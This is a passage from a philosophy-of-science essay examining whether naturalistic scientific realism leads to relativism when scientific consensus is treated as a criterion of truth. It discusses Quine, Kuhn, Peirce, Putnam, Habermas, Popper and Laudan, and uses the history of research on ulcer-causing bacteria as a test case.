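# Does naturalistic realism collapse into relativism? Scientific consensus as a criterion of truth

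## Naturalism, realism and relativism: the terms of the question

Scientific realism is the view that well-supported scientific theories are approximately true of a world that does not depend on what we think, including the parts nobody can observe. Naturalism is the view that we should answer questions about knowledge with the methods and results of the sciences, since philosophy has no prior and more secure foundation to offer. A number of philosophers of science have held both views since about 1980. Their critics argue that the combination leads to relativism, which realists set out to oppose. On this argument, someone who recognises no authority above science can in the end only point to what scientists accept, and then truth, or at least good evidence, becomes relative to a community.

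### What a scientific realist believes

Almost every author who discusses scientific realism defines it a little differently, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism*, most versions share three commitments, which concern the world, the language of science and our knowledge.

Realists hold that the things science investigates exist and have their properties whatever anyone believes about them. Boyd (1981), in *Scientific Realism and Naturalistic Epistemology*, adopts the slogan that reality is prior to thought. This view still allows people to choose how to sort things into kinds. Astronomers could have defined "planet" to include Pluto without changing its mass or orbit.

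Realists take the language of scientific theories literally. For them, a sentence about electrons is about electrons themselves, and it is true or false depending on what electrons are like. The logical empiricists, who were influential in the first half of the twentieth century, read such sentences differently because they wanted to tie all meaning to observation. On their approach, "electron" might mean something like "white streak in a cloud chamber". A cloud chamber is a device that physicists used to make the tracks of particles visible.

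The realist claim about knowledge is that our best theories, read in this literal way, are approximately true and that we have good reason to think so. Bas van Fraassen, one of realism's most influential critics, also reads theories literally and accepts that claims about unobservable things are true or false. But he recommends believing only what a theory implies about observable things and leaving the rest open, a position he calls constructive empiricism.

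The words "best" and "approximately" limit the realist claim. Realists defend only mature theories that have survived serious testing, and many also require a theory to have predicted something nobody knew beforehand. They expect even these theories to be wrong in places. Newton's mechanics is the usual example. Certain of Einstein's equations turn into Newton's as speeds become small compared with that of light, so realists say that Newton was close to the truth within that range. Several philosophers have tried to define closeness to the truth formally, but critics have found fault with each attempt, so the notion remains partly intuitive.

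A realist thinks that if you buy a good current chemistry textbook, you have good reason to believe roughly what it says about atoms, molecules and energy levels, because the chemists whose work it reports had good evidence. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* gives this example and compares it with the belief that the little books in pet shops get tropical fish about right. Philosophers don't dispute the belief about fish, but they have raised serious objections to trusting chemists about things that no one can see. The textbook's reader also sees very little of the chemists' evidence. The reader sees what chemists agree on, and the realist has to infer from that agreement that there is good evidence behind it.

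### Why naturalism came to seem attractive

Philosophers long hoped for something firmer than trust. Descartes wanted to base knowledge on what is certain, and others shared that ambition well after his death. In the 1920s Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist, tried to show how one could in principle rebuild all talk of the physical world out of sense experience, logic and set theory.

In *Epistemology Naturalized* (1969), Quine gave two reasons why this programme failed. Its followers had hoped to prove the truths of science from observation, but no set of observations entails even a modest generalisation, such as that all ravens are black, because it covers more cases than anyone has observed. They had also hoped to translate each sentence of science into sentences about experience. Quine thought this was impossible too, because a typical theoretical sentence predicts nothing by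 itself. Predictions follow from a large block of theory, so a failed prediction does not show which sentence in the block was wrong.

Quine concluded that philosophers would do better to study how people actually get from observations to theories, using psychology and any other relevant science. Earlier philosophers had ruled this out as circular, since it uses science to examine science. Quine answered that the circularity is a problem only for someone trying to validate science from outside, and that the quest for certainty behind that project was a lost cause. He thought that if we want to understand the link between observation and theory, we may use anything we know. He was fond of the logical empiricist Otto Neurath's comparison of us to sailors who have to rebuild their boat at sea while staying afloat in it.

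It is a good reply, but it does not give realists everything they need. Understanding how people come to hold theories does not show that they are right to hold them. The loss of certainty also does not rule out a more modest, fallible philosophy that still tries to judge science from outside.

Kitcher (1992), in *The Naturalists Return*, gives a different motive for naturalism. Human beings are fallible products of evolution, and it would be odd if facts about their minds had no bearing on how well they know things. He also reports an argument that whether a belief is justified depends on what produced it. A man might know that today is Sunday and that no buses run on Sundays, yet believe that no bus will come only because he read it in his horoscope. His belief isn't justified, even though it follows from things he knows. By the naturalist's own principles, the worth of agreement among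 scientists ought likewise to depend partly on what produced it.

Naturalists disagree about how far philosophy can still tell people how they ought to reason. Kitcher distinguishes conservative naturalists, who want to keep giving such advice, using scientific means, from radical ones, who think that it disappears or holds only within some local context. Giere (2005) explains in *Naturalized Philosophy of Science* that conservatives usually treat norms as conditional, in the form "if your goal is G, use method M". Whether M reliably achieves G is then an empirical question. For example, medical researchers testing whether a drug works don't tell patients who is getting it, and they can defend this rule by pointing to what goes wrong in trials without it.

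### Realists who argue as naturalists

Naturalistic realism defends scientific realism as a hypothesis about science that must itself be tested against evidence. In *Naturalism and Scientific Realism*, Cordero applies the label "naturalist realism" to any realism whose defenders argue inductively from the history of science and from current knowledge of how science works.

Cordero begins with William Whewell, a nineteenth-century philosopher of science who believed that no hypothesis had ever turned out to be false after explaining a class of facts it was not designed for. Early twentieth-century physics ended that confidence by showing that Newtonian mechanics, which had clearly passed Whewell's tests, was wrong about mass, gravitation and much else. The logical empiricists reacted by distrusting theory and relying on observation, but by the late 1950s most of them had admitted that their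 picture of science did not work.

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, the historian and philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn (1962) argued that scientists normally work within a paradigm, a shared body of theory, methods and values, and that in a revolution they replace it with an incompatible one. Kuhn never became a realist, but he insisted that one learns what science is from its actual history. Giere (1985), in *Philosophy of Science Naturalized*, credits him with proposing the kind of naturalized philosophy that Giere thinks is the only viable one.

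The naturalistic realists shared Kuhn's respect for history but resisted his conclusions. Boyd treated realism as a hypothesis that explains why scientists' predictions succeed so often. On this view, theories grow more successful because they become more nearly true. This is a form of the no-miracles argument, that the success of science would otherwise be inexplicable. Conversely, he also thought that a scientific realist must be a naturalist about philosophical method itself. Giere studied nuclear physicists at a cyclotron, a particle accelerator, and concluded that nobody could make sense of their work without supposing that they were producing and using protons. Kitcher, in a 1993 book, argued that scientists make progress by improving their concepts, their explanations and the questions they ask about a world that is independent of human cognition.

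A naturalist need not be a realist, however. Larry Laudan, an American philosopher, also tested claims about science against its history, and he came to the opposite conclusion. Scientists once had real empirical support for theories that posited caloric (heat as a fluid), phlogiston (a substance released by burning) and the ether (the medium of light), and later discarded all three. Laudan granted that science keeps improving at prediction and control, but denied that this gives us reason to believe its claims about unobservable things. Many sociologists of science are also naturalists, in that they study science scientifically, and few of them are realists. Good (2003), in *Taking the Naturalistic Turn Seriously*, goes further and suggests that the two positions may be incompatible, so that each might do better without the other. Even if they are compatible, naturalism determines how one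 should argue about realism but doesn't settle whether realism is true.

### Relativism about truth and relativism about justification

Two flatmates look at the same carton of milk. Anna goes by the printed date, which was yesterday, and believes the milk has gone off. Ben goes by the smell, which is fine, and believes it has not.

Suppose Anna believes that the milk has gone off and Ben believes that it hasn't. A relativist about justification thinks that Anna's belief is well supported by her standard and badly supported by Ben's, and that neither standard is better in any neutral sense. This relativist can still accept that the milk either has gone off or hasn't, so one of the two is wrong. A relativist about truth thinks that the milk has gone off for Anna but not for Ben, and that there is no further fact for either of them to be wrong about.

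Anna and Ben can settle the matter by drinking the milk, since both of them count a bad stomach as evidence. Relativists are more interested in people who disagree about what counts as evidence. Their favourite case, which the American philosopher Richard Rorty emphasised, is the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine over whether the earth goes round the sun. Galileo relied on what he saw through his telescope, Bellarmine on Scripture, and each had what he took to be good reasons for rejecting any standard that favoured the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology and Relativism* gives Paul Boghossian's influential definition of the relativism that people draw from such cases. On that definition, there are no absolute facts about which evidence justifies which belief; a person who calls a belief justified should mean that it is justified according to the system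 he accepts; and there are many such systems, none more correct than the rest. Boghossian thinks this view is incoherent, and some relativists object that he has misdescribed it.

Relativism about truth contradicts realism, which holds that the world is the same for everyone. Relativism about justification is compatible with such a world, but if it is correct, realists are not entitled to say that our best theories describe that world, because "best" means only best by our own standards. Refuting relativism about truth may therefore be the smaller part of defending realism.

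### Acceptance, belief and consensus

Accepting a theory, in the sense used here, means treating it as settled for research and teaching, which people can do without believing it is true. Bellarmine had no objection to the Copernican system as a useful instrument for accounting for the appearances, but he objected to believing it. Kuhn mentions an extreme case in which people still defend teaching earth-centred astronomy to surveyors, although everyone involved knows the theory is false.

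The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* lists, among the commitments of the strong realism of the 1970s, the claim that accepting a theory means believing it is at least approximately true. For van Fraassen, acceptance involves believing only that the theory gets the observable phenomena right. The difference has some practical importance because textbooks and curricula are direct evidence of what scientists accept but only indirect evidence of what they believe.

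Consensus is very wide but not necessarily complete agreement among the competent researchers in a field. It is a fact about people, and one can establish it by asking them or reading what they write. Researchers can agree to accept a theory while differing privately about whether to believe it. The members of a field also largely decide which of their colleagues are competent, so a field can, within limits, become unanimous by no longer counting dissenters as competent.

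### The problem

Quine held that we identify and describe reality "within science itself, and not in some prior philosophy" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine*). If he was right, a realist cannot appeal to any authority above science. Kuhn wrote of the choice between paradigms that "there is no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community". In the same passage he tells the historian to examine the impact of nature and of logic as well as the techniques of persuasion, so he did not mean that nature plays no part in the choice. Still, a naturalistic realist must look to science to learn whether a theory is true, and the answer he finds there seems to be whatever scientists currently agree on.

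Scientists can agree for bad reasons. They may have had the same teachers or depend on the same few people for jobs and grants, and they may say what their profession rewards regardless of the evidence. From outside, this kind of agreement can look very much like agreement compelled by the evidence.

Antirealists face this problem too. In *From Vicious Circle to Infinite Regress, and Back Again*, van Fraassen saw "a great danger of rampant, debilitating relativism" once philosophers had given up foundations, and he thought it crucial for his own empiricism to escape it. Giere replies that the charge of relativism presupposes a criterion from outside science for telling good science from bad, and that the long failure to agree on one is evidence that none exists. This is a fair answer to a critic who claims to have such a criterion, but it doesn't reassure someone who fears that nobody has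 one, because relativists already hold that view. Skorupski remarks in *Relativity, Realism and Consensus* that relativism has always seemed both to follow from a naturalistic attitude to mind and society and to undermine it.

There are three questions to answer. Philosophers have used "criterion" to mean both a definition of truth and a fallible sign of it, so in which sense, if either, could scientific consensus be a criterion? Does a realist who argues only from within science unintentionally become a relativist about truth or about justification? And how can we tell, using only the tools of science, whether scientists agree because of the evidence or because of how their profession works?

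## Agreement as a definition of truth and as evidence for it

The force of the charge of relativism depends on whether a "criterion" of truth is a definition or an indicator. A definition states what being true consists in, while an indicator is only a sign that a claim is true. The same agreement can make one claim true by definition and be evidence for another. When twelve jurors agree that a man is guilty, their agreement makes him guilty in law. It is also evidence that he committed the crime, but it can mislead, which is one reason there are appeal courts.

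Writers on science have connected agreement with truth or objectivity in at least four ways. On the actual-consensus definition, the boldest of these, a claim is true if the relevant community now agrees on it. On the ideal-consensus definition, a claim is true if inquirers would agree on it in ideal conditions, for instance after investigating for long enough. A more modest view is that agreement is evidence of truth, so a claim is more likely to be true if competent people agree on it. Karl Popper and the physicist John Ziman used agreement to explain what makes science objective, rather than what makes a claim true.

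Hardly any philosopher has defended the actual-consensus definition without qualification. It still needs examining because critics of naturalistic realism think the realist is forced to accept it.

### Truth as what a community now agrees on

The logician Alfred Tarski held that any acceptable account of truth has to fit a simple pattern, the T-scheme: "P" is true if and only if P. For example, "Electrons have negative charge" is true if and only if electrons have negative charge. This is not a definition of truth, and people with very different views of truth accept it. Sankey (2001), in *Realism, Method and Truth*, used it against philosophers who identify truth with justification. His argument works just as well if one puts consensus in place of justification:

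1. "P" is true if and only if P.
2. "P" is true if and only if there is consensus that P.
3. Therefore, P if and only if there is consensus that P.

Line 1 is the T-scheme and line 2 is the definition. Line 3 follows because each gives a condition for the truth of "P", so the two conditions must hold or fail together. Line 3 does not contain the word "true". In the example, it becomes the claim that electrons have negative charge if and only if there is consensus that they do, which is a claim about electrons.

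A defender might reply that line 3 is harmless, because two things can go together without either depending on the other. If physicists were good enough to agree on every fact about electrons and never on a falsehood, line 3 would hold for electrons, and a realist could accept that. But line 2 would then describe the physicists' record, when it is supposed to be a definition. If being true just is being agreed on, then had physicists agreed on something else, line 3 would still have held and electrons would have been different. For a realist, as Sankey insists, the dependence goes the other way, and the statement that electrons have negative charge is true because they do have it.

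The other way to resist the argument is to give up line 1 and hold that claims are only ever true for a community, so that "P is true for today's physicists" does not imply P. Then nothing follows about electrons. But "true for today's physicists" now means only "accepted by today's physicists". This becomes a view about truth only if one adds that there is no further fact about whether P, which is relativism about truth.

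### What caused stomach ulcers in 1970

Peptic ulcers are sores in the lining of the stomach or the duodenum, the part of the gut just after it. *Helicobacter Pylori in Peptic Ulcer Disease* (1994), the statement of a US National Institutes of Health consensus conference, summarizes what doctors had believed about their cause. Early in the twentieth century, doctors blamed stress and diet, and prescribed bed rest and bland food. Later they blamed stomach acid and prescribed antacids, followed after 1971 by much better drugs that reduce acid secretion. The ulcers healed, but they often came back.

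In 1982 two Australian doctors, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall, isolated a spiral bacterium, now called *Helicobacter pylori*, from the stomach lining. *Schistosomes, Liver Flukes and Helicobacter pylori* (1994), a review by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, dates the first report of spiral bacteria in the stomach to 1899.

The 1994 panel recommended that doctors give every ulcer patient with the infection antimicrobial drugs as well as drugs against acid. Its strongest evidence was that fewer than 10 per cent of patients had another ulcer within a year once the bacterium was gone. Nearly all patients with duodenal ulcers were infected, as were 80 per cent of those whose stomach ulcers did not come from painkillers such as aspirin. But most infected people never develop an ulcer, and researchers had no animal in which to reproduce the disease, so the panel wrote only that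 the infection appeared to play an "important contributory role" in causing ulcers. After a Canadian conference three years later, Hunt and Thomson (1998) wrote without such reservations in *Canadian Helicobacter pylori Consensus Conference* that the infection can cause ulcers and that eradicating it can cure them. Formal agreement on treatment therefore came before equally plain agreement on the cause.

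Doctors in 1970 did not agree that infection with this bacterium was a cause of many ulcers that year, and hardly any of them had considered the claim. On the actual-consensus definition, the claim was therefore false in 1970, and given line 3, the infection was not causing those ulcers. Doctors today do agree on the claim, so by the same definition the infection was causing ulcers in those same patients in 1970.

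Someone who wants to keep the definition of truth as agreement can say that the past changed, so that people hospitalized with ulcers in 1970 acquired a different cause for them about 25 years later, but nobody will want to say that. They can say instead that acid was the cause for the doctors of 1970 and bacteria are the cause for us, with no further fact about which is right. This is relativism about truth, and it implies that Warren and Marshall did not discover anything that other doctors had got wrong. It also fails to explain why patients who took only acid-reducing drugs kept getting ulcers, while most patients who got rid of the bacterium did not, whatever their doctors agreed about.

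He might also decide that today's consensus alone settles what was true in 1970 as well as what is true now. That gives one answer for everybody, but it makes the cause of an ulcer in 1970 depend on what people believe in another century. The natural reason for preferring the judgment of today's doctors is that they know more about ulcers, which presupposes that there was something to know.

The years in between raise a separate difficulty, because at some point in the 1980s doctors must have agreed neither that the infection was a cause of ulcers nor that it was not. Since they did not agree that it was a cause, line 3 implies that it was not one. Since they did not agree that it was not a cause, line 3 applied to the denial implies that the denial is wrong too. The same contradiction arises on any question about which a community is divided or has no opinion. One could allow some claims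 to be neither true nor false, but that again means giving up the T-scheme.

If agreement is only evidence of truth, a mistaken consensus is not a problem for the view. Most doctors in 1970 agreed that ulcers had nothing to do with bacteria, and they were wrong. They were not wrong about everything, since the 1994 panel still recommended acid-reducing drugs.

### Peirce and the final opinion

Charles Sanders Peirce, the founder of American pragmatism, gave the classic version of the ideal-consensus definition in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878). He thought that our idea of a thing is just our idea of its effects. He found only one effect common to all real things, that they cause beliefs, so to explain reality he had to say how true beliefs differ from false ones.

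Peirce drew his definition of truth from the practice of science. One scientist measures the speed of light from the transits of Venus, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others by the laboratory methods of Fizeau and Foucault. Their results may differ at first, but they converge as each scientist improves his method. Peirce concluded that by truth we mean the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate", and that the real is what this opinion represents.

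Peirce had earlier defined the real as whatever is independent of what anybody thinks, and he saw that the two accounts might seem to conflict. He replied that reality does not depend on what you or I or any finite number of people think, though it is not independent of thought in general. He allowed that perversity might make the whole human race accept some arbitrary proposition for as long as humanity lasted. If another species then investigated the question far enough, it would still reach the true opinion. On Peirce's view, then, the doctors of 1970 were wrong because further investigation overturned what they agreed on, and the truth about ulcers is the same for every community because every community that kept investigating would arrive at it.

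An obvious objection to defining truth as agreement is that some facts have left no trace. Peirce raised it himself, mentioning the lost books of the ancients, and answered that it is unphilosophical to suppose that any clear question would stay unanswered if investigation went far enough. He pointed out that hardly anyone would have said, a few years earlier, that we could know what the stars are made of.

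This is not a strong reply. The starlight was still arriving, so the evidence was there for anyone who learned to use it. But there may be no evidence left of what was in a book that burned in antiquity, if no one who mentioned it had read it. If no amount of inquiry would establish what the book contained, Peirce's definition implies that there is no truth about what it contained. Peirce called the convergence of opinion a great hope, and one can share that hope without making it part of the meaning of "true".

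Some philosophers accept a consequence of this kind. Michael Dummett argued that anyone who ties truth to what people could in principle find out must stop assuming that every statement is either true or false. Wright (2000), in *Truth as Sort of Epistemic*, points out that a follower of Peirce can consistently give up this assumption too. But the follower must then decline to say that the lost book either did or did not mention Socrates, and most people will find that harder to accept than the idea that some facts are lost.

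Peirce often wrote as if inquirers would in fact come to agree. Wright notes that most philosophers now use "Peircean" for a more cautious view, that the true claims are those investigators would agree on if they could carry inquiry to an ideal limit, and he doubts that Peirce ever clearly held it. The cautious view could be true even if humanity loses interest or dies out before reaching that limit, but it depends on what "ideal" means.

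### Putnam's internal realism and the word "ideal"

From the late 1970s, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam defended a view of this family, which he called internal realism. He rejected what he called metaphysical realism, which allows that a theory could do ideally well on every test we have for a good theory and still be false. Putnam thought this made no sense. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) he described truth as an idealisation of rational acceptability, so that a statement is true if people would be justified in believing it in ideal conditions. He compared these conditions to the frictionless surfaces of physics, which nobody can make. A claim that doctors were justified in believing in 1970 could therefore be false.

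Many readers took him to mean one final state of complete knowledge. He later protested that the idea had never occurred to him, and that no situation could be ideal for answering every question at once. He wrote that the ideal way to judge whether there is a chair in his study is to be in the study with the light on, with good eyesight and a clear head, and to look. He soon preferred to speak of better and worse positions for judging a particular statement.

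If an "ideal" position means whatever position it takes to get the answer right, then, as Wright observes, even an extreme realist has no reason to deny that a claim is true if and only if people in that position would believe it. But he learns nothing about truth from this, because "right" already means "true".

To avoid this, one has to describe the conditions without mentioning truth, as Putnam did with his chair. That is much harder for a scientific question. Careful doctors in 1970 could have listed what a good position for judging the cause of ulcers required, such as examining the stomach, measuring its acid and comparing treatments. They would not have listed searching the lining for bacteria, and we would only because we know that the bacteria are there. Today's list may also have gaps, and then people could satisfy every item and agree on something false. Requiring that the list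 have no gaps would bring truth back into the conditions.

In 1982 Alvin Plantinga, another American philosopher, raised a logical difficulty that Wright develops. Creating the conditions for checking a claim can change whether it is true. Suppose the best way to judge whether Putnam's study is empty is to stand inside and look. On the definition, the study is empty if and only if someone standing in it would believe it was empty. Nobody standing there with a clear head would believe that, so the definition implies that the study can never be empty.

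One can get round this by looking through the keyhole, but no similar method works for the claim that inquiry will never reach ideal conditions. If truth is what people would believe in ideal conditions, that claim is not true, because people in those conditions would not believe it. It follows that inquiry will reach ideal conditions one day, which nobody should be able to prove from a definition of truth.

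Sankey originally aimed his T-scheme argument at internal realism, and he also objected that internal realism is a form of idealism. If truth is justification, he argued, then electrons have negative charge if and only if we are justified in believing that they do, which makes the world depend on our minds. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, Michael Devitt had already made the same accusation in 1983.

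Sankey's statement of the argument is a little unfair to Putnam. "Justified" in its conclusion sounds like it means justified for us now, but Putnam meant justified in ideal conditions, and on his view nobody changes an electron by changing their mind. His view still ties the facts about electrons to what suitably placed thinkers would conclude, and whether this matters depends on which explains the other. If ideal inquirers would agree that electrons have negative charge because electrons do have it, their agreement is a perfect indicator of truth, and a realist has no reason to object. If an electron's having negative charge consists in the fact that ideal inquirers would agree on it, then the world depends on minds in a general way, although no particular person or community controls it. Only the second view defines truth as agreement, and it is hard to see why inquirers would agree about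 electrons if not because of what electrons are like.

### Why Habermas and Putnam changed their minds

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas focused on the discussion that produces agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he wrote in the early 1970s that the condition for a statement's truth is "the potential assent of all others", and he tied this to an ideal speech situation. He later named the presuppositions he thought most important in any serious argument: nobody who could make a relevant contribution is left out, everyone has an equal voice, people say honestly what they think, and nobody is coerced.

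This improves on counting how many people agree, since agreement reached out of fear, or after silencing a dissenter, no longer qualifies. But if the stomach specialists of 1970 had met these conditions perfectly, discussing the available evidence openly and as equals, they would most likely have agreed that bacteria played no part in ulcers. Free discussion removes some bad reasons for agreeing, but it does not supply evidence that nobody has collected. If the discussion must also continue until all the evidence is in, the view becomes Peirce's and has the same problem with lost facts.

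Habermas soon saw difficulties in the theory and never allowed his main essay on it to appear in English. He came to hold that the objective world, not ideal consensus, makes statements true. He kept ideal consensus as the definition of moral rightness, because he thought moral judgments do not refer to an independent world in the same way. Reviewing Habermas's *Truth and Justification*, Rorty (2003) reported that Habermas had given up the idea of truth as correspondence but still insisted on a "justification-transcendent standard", one that goes beyond anything we can justify to each other. Rorty thought we could do without such a standard, and added that followers of the pragmatist John Dewey would see this as a step backwards.

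Putnam moved in the same direction. By about 1990 he had given up internal realism for what he called natural realism, the ordinary view that there is a world we perceive and talk about. His example in the Dewey Lectures, published in 1994, was Lizzie Borden, whom a Massachusetts jury acquitted in 1893 of murdering her father and stepmother. We may never establish whether she killed them with an axe. If the sentence that she did is true, Putnam wrote, it is true simply because she did. In this case, truth goes beyond what we can recognise only because some killers are never caught.

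Wright thinks Putnam gave up more than he had to. He proposes to connect truth and belief only where good conditions actually hold: if someone were to judge P in good enough conditions, P would be true if and only if they believed it. The rule therefore implies nothing about an empty study, where nobody is in a position to look. It also allows for lost facts, since an eyewitness could have judged what happened in the Borden house even if nobody can now. Wright argues that this still rules out an ideal theory that is false. But he grants that it is not an analysis of truth, because it offers no equivalent for "P is true", so the most defensible remnant of the ideal-consensus view does not define truth.

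### Popper and Ziman on objectivity

Popper proposed in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that scientific statements are objective in that different people can test them. He later illustrated this with a Robinson Crusoe who builds laboratories on his island, does careful experiments and writes scientific papers about them. Popper did not regard this work as fully scientific, even if its results happened to match ours, because nobody else could check it and correct Crusoe's peculiar prejudices. So Crusoe's results could be true without being objective in Popper's sense, and a result that anyone can test may be false. Popper accepted Tarski's account of truth, which he took to support the idea that a true statement corresponds to the facts.

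Popper also gave agreement a role in testing. Tests have to end somewhere, and they end with simple reports that researchers agree to accept, for instance that a pointer stands at five. He admitted that accepting such a report is a decision and to that extent a convention, though anyone who doubts the report can test it in turn. This may well encourage relativism about justification, but not about truth, because the researchers' decision to stop checking does not affect where the pointer stands.

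Ziman went further in *Public Knowledge* (1968), where he took the goal of science to be the widest possible agreement among rational people. He later distinguished results that have won general agreement from results in a form that makes agreement possible, meaning that other scientists can understand them well enough to accept them or object for good reasons. The second kind is close to what Popper wanted. The first kind is achieved by a community, and someone who forgot that communities make mistakes could come to define truth as actual consensus. Ziman's account of what scientists aim at does not require that definition.

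Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, distinguishes three senses of objectivity. The world is objective because it doesn't depend on us, truth is objective because it depends on the world and not on belief, and methods are objective when they keep out bias and personal interest. He thinks scientists agree so widely because they share such methods. Popper and Ziman were concerned with the objectivity of methods and of the knowledge they yield. A realist can accept most of what they wrote about it, since requiring that others be able to check a result is a sensible precaution for fallible people studying an independent world.

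### Which views lead to relativism

Only the actual-consensus definition leads directly to relativism about truth, because different communities agree on different things. If one community's agreement determines what is true for everybody, truth depends on that community's minds but is not relative.

Ideal consensus, at least when its defenders mean it as a definition of truth, also makes truth depend on minds, but it need not make truth relative. Whether it does depends on Peirce's open assumption that all who investigate would end up with the same opinion. If two communities with different standards could each investigate forever and settle on incompatible opinions, each would have its own truth. A follower of Peirce can't rule this out by saying that both communities are studying the same world and that the world would correct one of them. That is a good reason to expect agreement, but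 it is the realist's reason, because it assumes that the world is a certain way before anyone agrees about it.

Treating agreement as evidence of truth, or requiring that others can test scientific results, does not imply that truth is relative or depends on minds. A naturalistic realist can therefore look to scientific consensus to find out what is true without supposing that consensus makes anything true. The realist still has to explain why anyone should trust consensus. Any reason given will itself be a scientific finding, and a relativist about justification will reply that it is a good reason only by the standards of those who already accept science.

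## The argument that naturalism turns realism into relativism

A relativist about justification can develop this reply into an argument that naturalistic realists are relativists without knowing it. The argument has six steps:

1. No standpoint outside science justifies its claims.
2. The standards that scientific communities accept settle what counts as justification in science.
3. These standards vary, and no neutral standard ranks them.
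4. So justification is relative to a community.
5. The realist's only ground for calling a theory true is that it is justified.
6. So anyone who calls a theory true means only that a community accepts it.

Step 4 is relativism about justification, and step 6 is relativism about truth. The argument draws on several philosophers, most importantly Quine, who accepted step 1, and Kuhn, who supplied the best-known wording of step 2. Both denied that they were relativists, so the argument is meant to show that they were committed to more than they admitted.

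### Quine on judging truth from inside science

Step 1 is naturalism put as a denial. Quine thought that our evidence for molecules is of the same kind as our evidence for tables. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that in both cases we have a theory that organises our experience in a simple, familiar and fruitful way by positing certain objects, and that having evidence for those objects is just having such a theory. People can still ask whether molecules are real, but they have to ask in the language they already speak and answer by the usual scientific procedures.

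In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine called scientific method the last arbiter of truth, but he refused to define truth by it. Peirce had been tempted to do so, taking the true theory to be the limit that inquiry approaches. Quine objected that the idea of a limit depends on "nearer than", which is defined for numbers but not for theories. He also saw no reason to expect a single best theory. He thought countless theories might tie for first place even given all the sensory evidence that human beings will ever have.

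That seems to lead straight to relativism. If several theories tie, and "true" makes sense only for someone speaking from within a theory, we could apparently say that each is true for the people who hold it. Quine asked himself whether he had settled for this and answered "Not so", because we go on taking our own science seriously. To call the sentence "The atomic weight of sodium is 23" true is in effect to say that the atomic weight of sodium is 23, and a chemist says that without adding "for us". Within our own changing body of doctrine, Quine wrote, "we can judge truth as earnestly and absolutely as can be", subject to correction.

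This reply seems right about truth. Someone who says that each theory is true for its own community is talking about all theories from a position outside them, and step 1 rules out such a position for everyone, including relativists. But the defender of a rival theory can speak just as earnestly from inside his own. Quine can tell him that he is wrong, but the reply doesn't give the defender a reason that he must recognise. The reply therefore blocks step 6 but not step 4.

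### Kuhn on circular arguments and progress

Kuhn's remark that no standard is higher than the assent of the relevant community ends a passage about circular arguments. When two schools disagree about paradigms, each uses its own paradigm to defend that paradigm. Kuhn did not think this made the arguments wrong or useless, since a defender can show clearly what scientific work will be like for those who come over, and this can be very persuasive. But it can't compel anyone who declines to "step into the circle", because the two sides do not share enough premises and values. The passage supports step 3 as well as step 2.

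Many readers saw Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* as relativist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a 1964 review by Dudley Shapere stressed the book's relativist implications and set the terms of the later debate. Kuhn replied in a postscript to the 1970 second edition that later theories are better than earlier ones at solving puzzles, often in quite different environments. "That is not a relativist's position", he wrote, and he called himself a convinced believer in scientific progress.

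Critics tended to dismiss this as an evasion. McGrew, in *Scientific Progress, Relativism, and Self-Refutation*, treats it as a serious answer but argues that it does not rescue Kuhn, and he blames the length of the controversy on Kuhn's elusive prose. The answer's main weakness is that, on Kuhn's own account, scientists learn from their paradigm which puzzles are worth solving and what a solution looks like, so a count of solved puzzles may depend on the counter's paradigm. Even if the answer works, it offers a realist little, because in the same postscript Kuhn rejected the idea that successive theories come closer to what is really there.

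Kuhn had a better reply to step 3. He later emphasised that scientists of different periods have shared more or less the same five values: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Freedman (2006), in *Normative Naturalism and Epistemic Relativism*, mentions this as Kuhn's way of partly preserving the rationality of science. If Kuhn was right, communities differ less in their standards than in how they apply and weigh them. Two astronomers who both value accuracy and simplicity can still disagree about Copernicus, but each understands the other's standards.

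### Can anything rank the standards?

Step 3 combines a historical claim, that standards vary, with a philosophical claim, that there is no neutral way to rank them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two arguments for the philosophical claim.

Harvey Siegel, a critic of relativism, calls one argument for it "No Neutrality, Therefore Relativism". According to this argument, Galileo and Bellarmine had no neutral standard for choosing between the telescope and Scripture, so their dispute has no non-relative resolution.

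This argument is too quick, because the lack of a standard that both parties accept may show only that one of them is being unreasonable. A patient who accepts no evidence except his horoscope shares no neutral standard with his doctor, but hardly anyone concludes that the two are equally well placed to say what is wrong with him. The relativist can fairly ask by whose standards the patient is unreasonable, but is then assuming that no standard is better than the rest unless everyone accepts it, which is roughly what the argument was supposed to prove.

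Sankey, who is not a relativist, constructed the other argument on the relativist's behalf from an ancient sceptical puzzle. Any rule for justifying beliefs needs justifying itself. If we justify it by a further rule, that rule needs justifying too, and we never finish. If we justify it by itself, we argue in a circle. So all rules have equal standing, and the only justification left comes from the rules in force where people live.

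Markus Seidel objects that if every rule is equally unjustified, the natural conclusion is scepticism, and the relativist has to explain how an unjustified rule can justify anything just because a community follows it. J. Adam Carter objects that the relativist assumes no theory of justification can deal with the regress, although philosophers have proposed several. Some end the regress at basic beliefs, some rely on the mutual support of many beliefs, and a few allow reasons to go on forever. Quine's picture of sailors rebuilding their boat at sea is a version of the mutual-support view. A naturalist who adopts it accepts step 1 but already has some reason to doubt that all standards are equal.

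### Laudan's naturalistic defence of standards

Laudan, who called his position normative naturalism, tried to show in detail how someone who gives up an outside standpoint can still rank standards. He opposed both realism and relativism, but a realist can borrow his method if it works.

Laudan began with rules of method, which he read in the conditional form that Giere describes. (A hypothesis is ad hoc if someone adds it only to save a theory from a failed prediction.) He took "Avoid ad hoc hypotheses" as advice to people who want theories that make very risky predictions, and he held that the history of science contains evidence about whether the advice works. Two communities with the same goal can use such evidence to settle a dispute over method, without any neutral standard beyond the one they use for other questions of fact.

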